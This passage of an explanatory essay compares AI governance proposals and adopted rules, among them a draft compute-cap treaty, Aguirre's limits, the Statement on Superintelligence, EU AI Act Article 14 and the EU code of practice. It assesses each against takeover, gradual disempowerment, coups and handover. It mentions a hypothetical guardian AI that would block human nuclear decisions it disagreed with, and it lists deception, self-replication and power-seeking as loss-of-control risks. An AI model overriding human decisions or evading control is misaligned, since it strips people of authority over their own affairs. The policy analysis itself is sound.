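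Other critics think the plan is too complicated for real officials. One of them, in the discussion with the AI Futures Project, imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI "smoother". In his scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish, and three other developers copy the method before the regulator reaches a view. He would rather destroy the advanced chip factories, because he thinks governments are better at controlling buildings than ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of chips would be worth far more in a world where nobody else had any.

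Much of the argument depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the critics if AI were a normal technology and would be closer to the plan if superintelligence were due in 2030. He said he doesn't know which is true. He suggested that the two camps should agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown acceptable. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because AI companies have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

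Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he possibly regrets a story in which almost nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

### Two stricter proposals

In November 2025 a group of AI safety researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent superintelligence until somebody can develop it safely. Like AI 2040, it relies on tracking chips and on a coalition led by the United States and China, but it would stop AI progress rather than steer it. The draft would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in two ordinary servers, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. People could keep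 using existing AI.

Limits on computing get weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 10²⁷ today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, whereas AI 2040 requires companies to publish such research. A ban would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but officials would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. The researchers admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism and gives up both benefits from better AI and America's lead, but they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

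Aguirre proposes a different limit in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that AI becomes a replacement for people when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with two of the three can be a very useful tool. A program that predicts protein shapes is very good at that task but does nothing else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. Aguirre would permit such tools and prohibit systems that have all three qualities at a superhuman level.

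He proposes several rules to enforce this. Companies would report their large uses of computing. Governments would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft agreement's limit, and cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Developers of systems that combine the three qualities would be liable for harm even if they had been careful, while makers of narrower tools would face lighter rules.

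Of the three proposals, Aguirre's deals most directly with gradual disempowerment, because someone still has to use a tool. But it may be the hardest to apply. Companies can connect several tools with a little software to get something that behaves like an agent, and the agents of 2026 already combine the three qualities to some degree. Using a tool also doesn't guarantee much authority if nobody has time to check its work, and tools would be enough for a dictator to hold power.

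The draft agreement and Aguirre's rules would prevent a handover as long as governments enforced them. Both allow people to lift the limits once they have good enough evidence of safety, and leave open what happens afterwards. Nate Soares, who favours a full shutdown, hopes that a serious attempt at AI 2040 would frighten leaders into one. According to Mowshowitz, Soares expects that humans and AI working together on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway.

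### Public calls for a ban or a slowdown

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Its reasons include extinction, human disempowerment, and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control".

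The first signatories agree on little else, but evidently dislike the idea of anyone building this technology without asking them. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

The statement's first condition, scientific agreement that superintelligence is controllable, concerns control of a system, while its second, public support, concerns who decides for society. The second condition would be hard to meet in Plan A's final two years even if the science went perfectly. But the statement doesn't rule out a handover, because a well-informed public could support one.

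An accompanying poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the institute that commissioned the poll was campaigning for a ban and many respondents had probably thought little about the subject. But the gap is wide enough that better wording would probably not reverse it. The question was about development, so it doesn't show how many people would accept an AI government they believed to be safe.

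Calls to slow down came from inside the industry in 2026. After AI 2040 appeared, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to coordinate with one another and be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo says that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators can report a problem, but only the other two steps would relieve competitive pressure, and no company can take them alone. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House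 accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

### The rules that governments have adopted

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. The law dates from 2024, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others,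 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article protects control of a system, one decision at a time. It would probably have covered the Dutch program that scored childcare claims, and it might have given officials the explanations they lacked. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because the Act leaves out software that merely carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's division by 26. The article also can't make overseers use their power to disagree, which Polish job-centre clerks had but hardly ever used. And the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a president from buying AI soldiers that obey nobody else.

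The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must examine. It defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible sources. A company that signs must test for the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and hold back any model that exceeds that level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce serious risks in some way.

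Of the adopted rules, this one comes closest to Carlsmith's argument about takeover. But a model could pass every test for loss of control and still obey a would-be dictator, or take over most of a country's office work as instructed. The code includes one risk that concerns society more directly, large-scale harmful manipulation, which is relevant to the experiments in persuasion.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The one-sentence statement provides for no inspectors or penalties and does not define human control. A president who had six minutes to respond to an AI's warning of an attack would comply with it just by approving a launch. Still, because few decisions bind people more completely, the statement concerns human control over society rather than over a product.

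The 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons also fits badly with AI 2040. Alexander's guardian would not start a nuclear war, but it would stop humans from using the weapons when it disagreed. That is compatible with the promise if human control means only that no machine can launch the weapons, which protects people's lives, but not if it means that humans can launch them, which protects people's authority. The two governments did not have to choose between these readings in 2024 because nobody was offering them a machine that would block a human decision to launch.

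### What each measure would protect

| Measure | Control of | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Coup | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040 | Both, until 2040 | Main target | Mostly open | Second target, but adds surveillance | Delays it |
| Draft agreement | Mainly systems | Main target | Limits it to what existing AI can do | Existing AI could still help | Blocks it while in force |
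| Aguirre's rules | Both | Main target | Partly addressed | Mostly open | Blocks it while in force |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Both | Calls for a ban | Names it as a concern | Open for lesser AI | Needs public support |
| Article 14 | Systems | Mostly open | Keeps a human reviewer for some decisions | Exempts the military | Open |
| EU code of practice | Mainly systems | Tests for warning signs | Open | Mostly open | Open |
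| Nuclear statement | One decision for society | Narrow protection | Open | Open | Rules out one power |

Gradual disempowerment gets the least attention because it breaks no limit that inspectors can measure. A ministry could use only approved models, trained below every cap and tested for loss of control, and have a trained official sign each decision, yet its staff might still decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting the major decisions that AI mainly makes, which would at least reveal the problem, but none of the adopted rules requires such a count.
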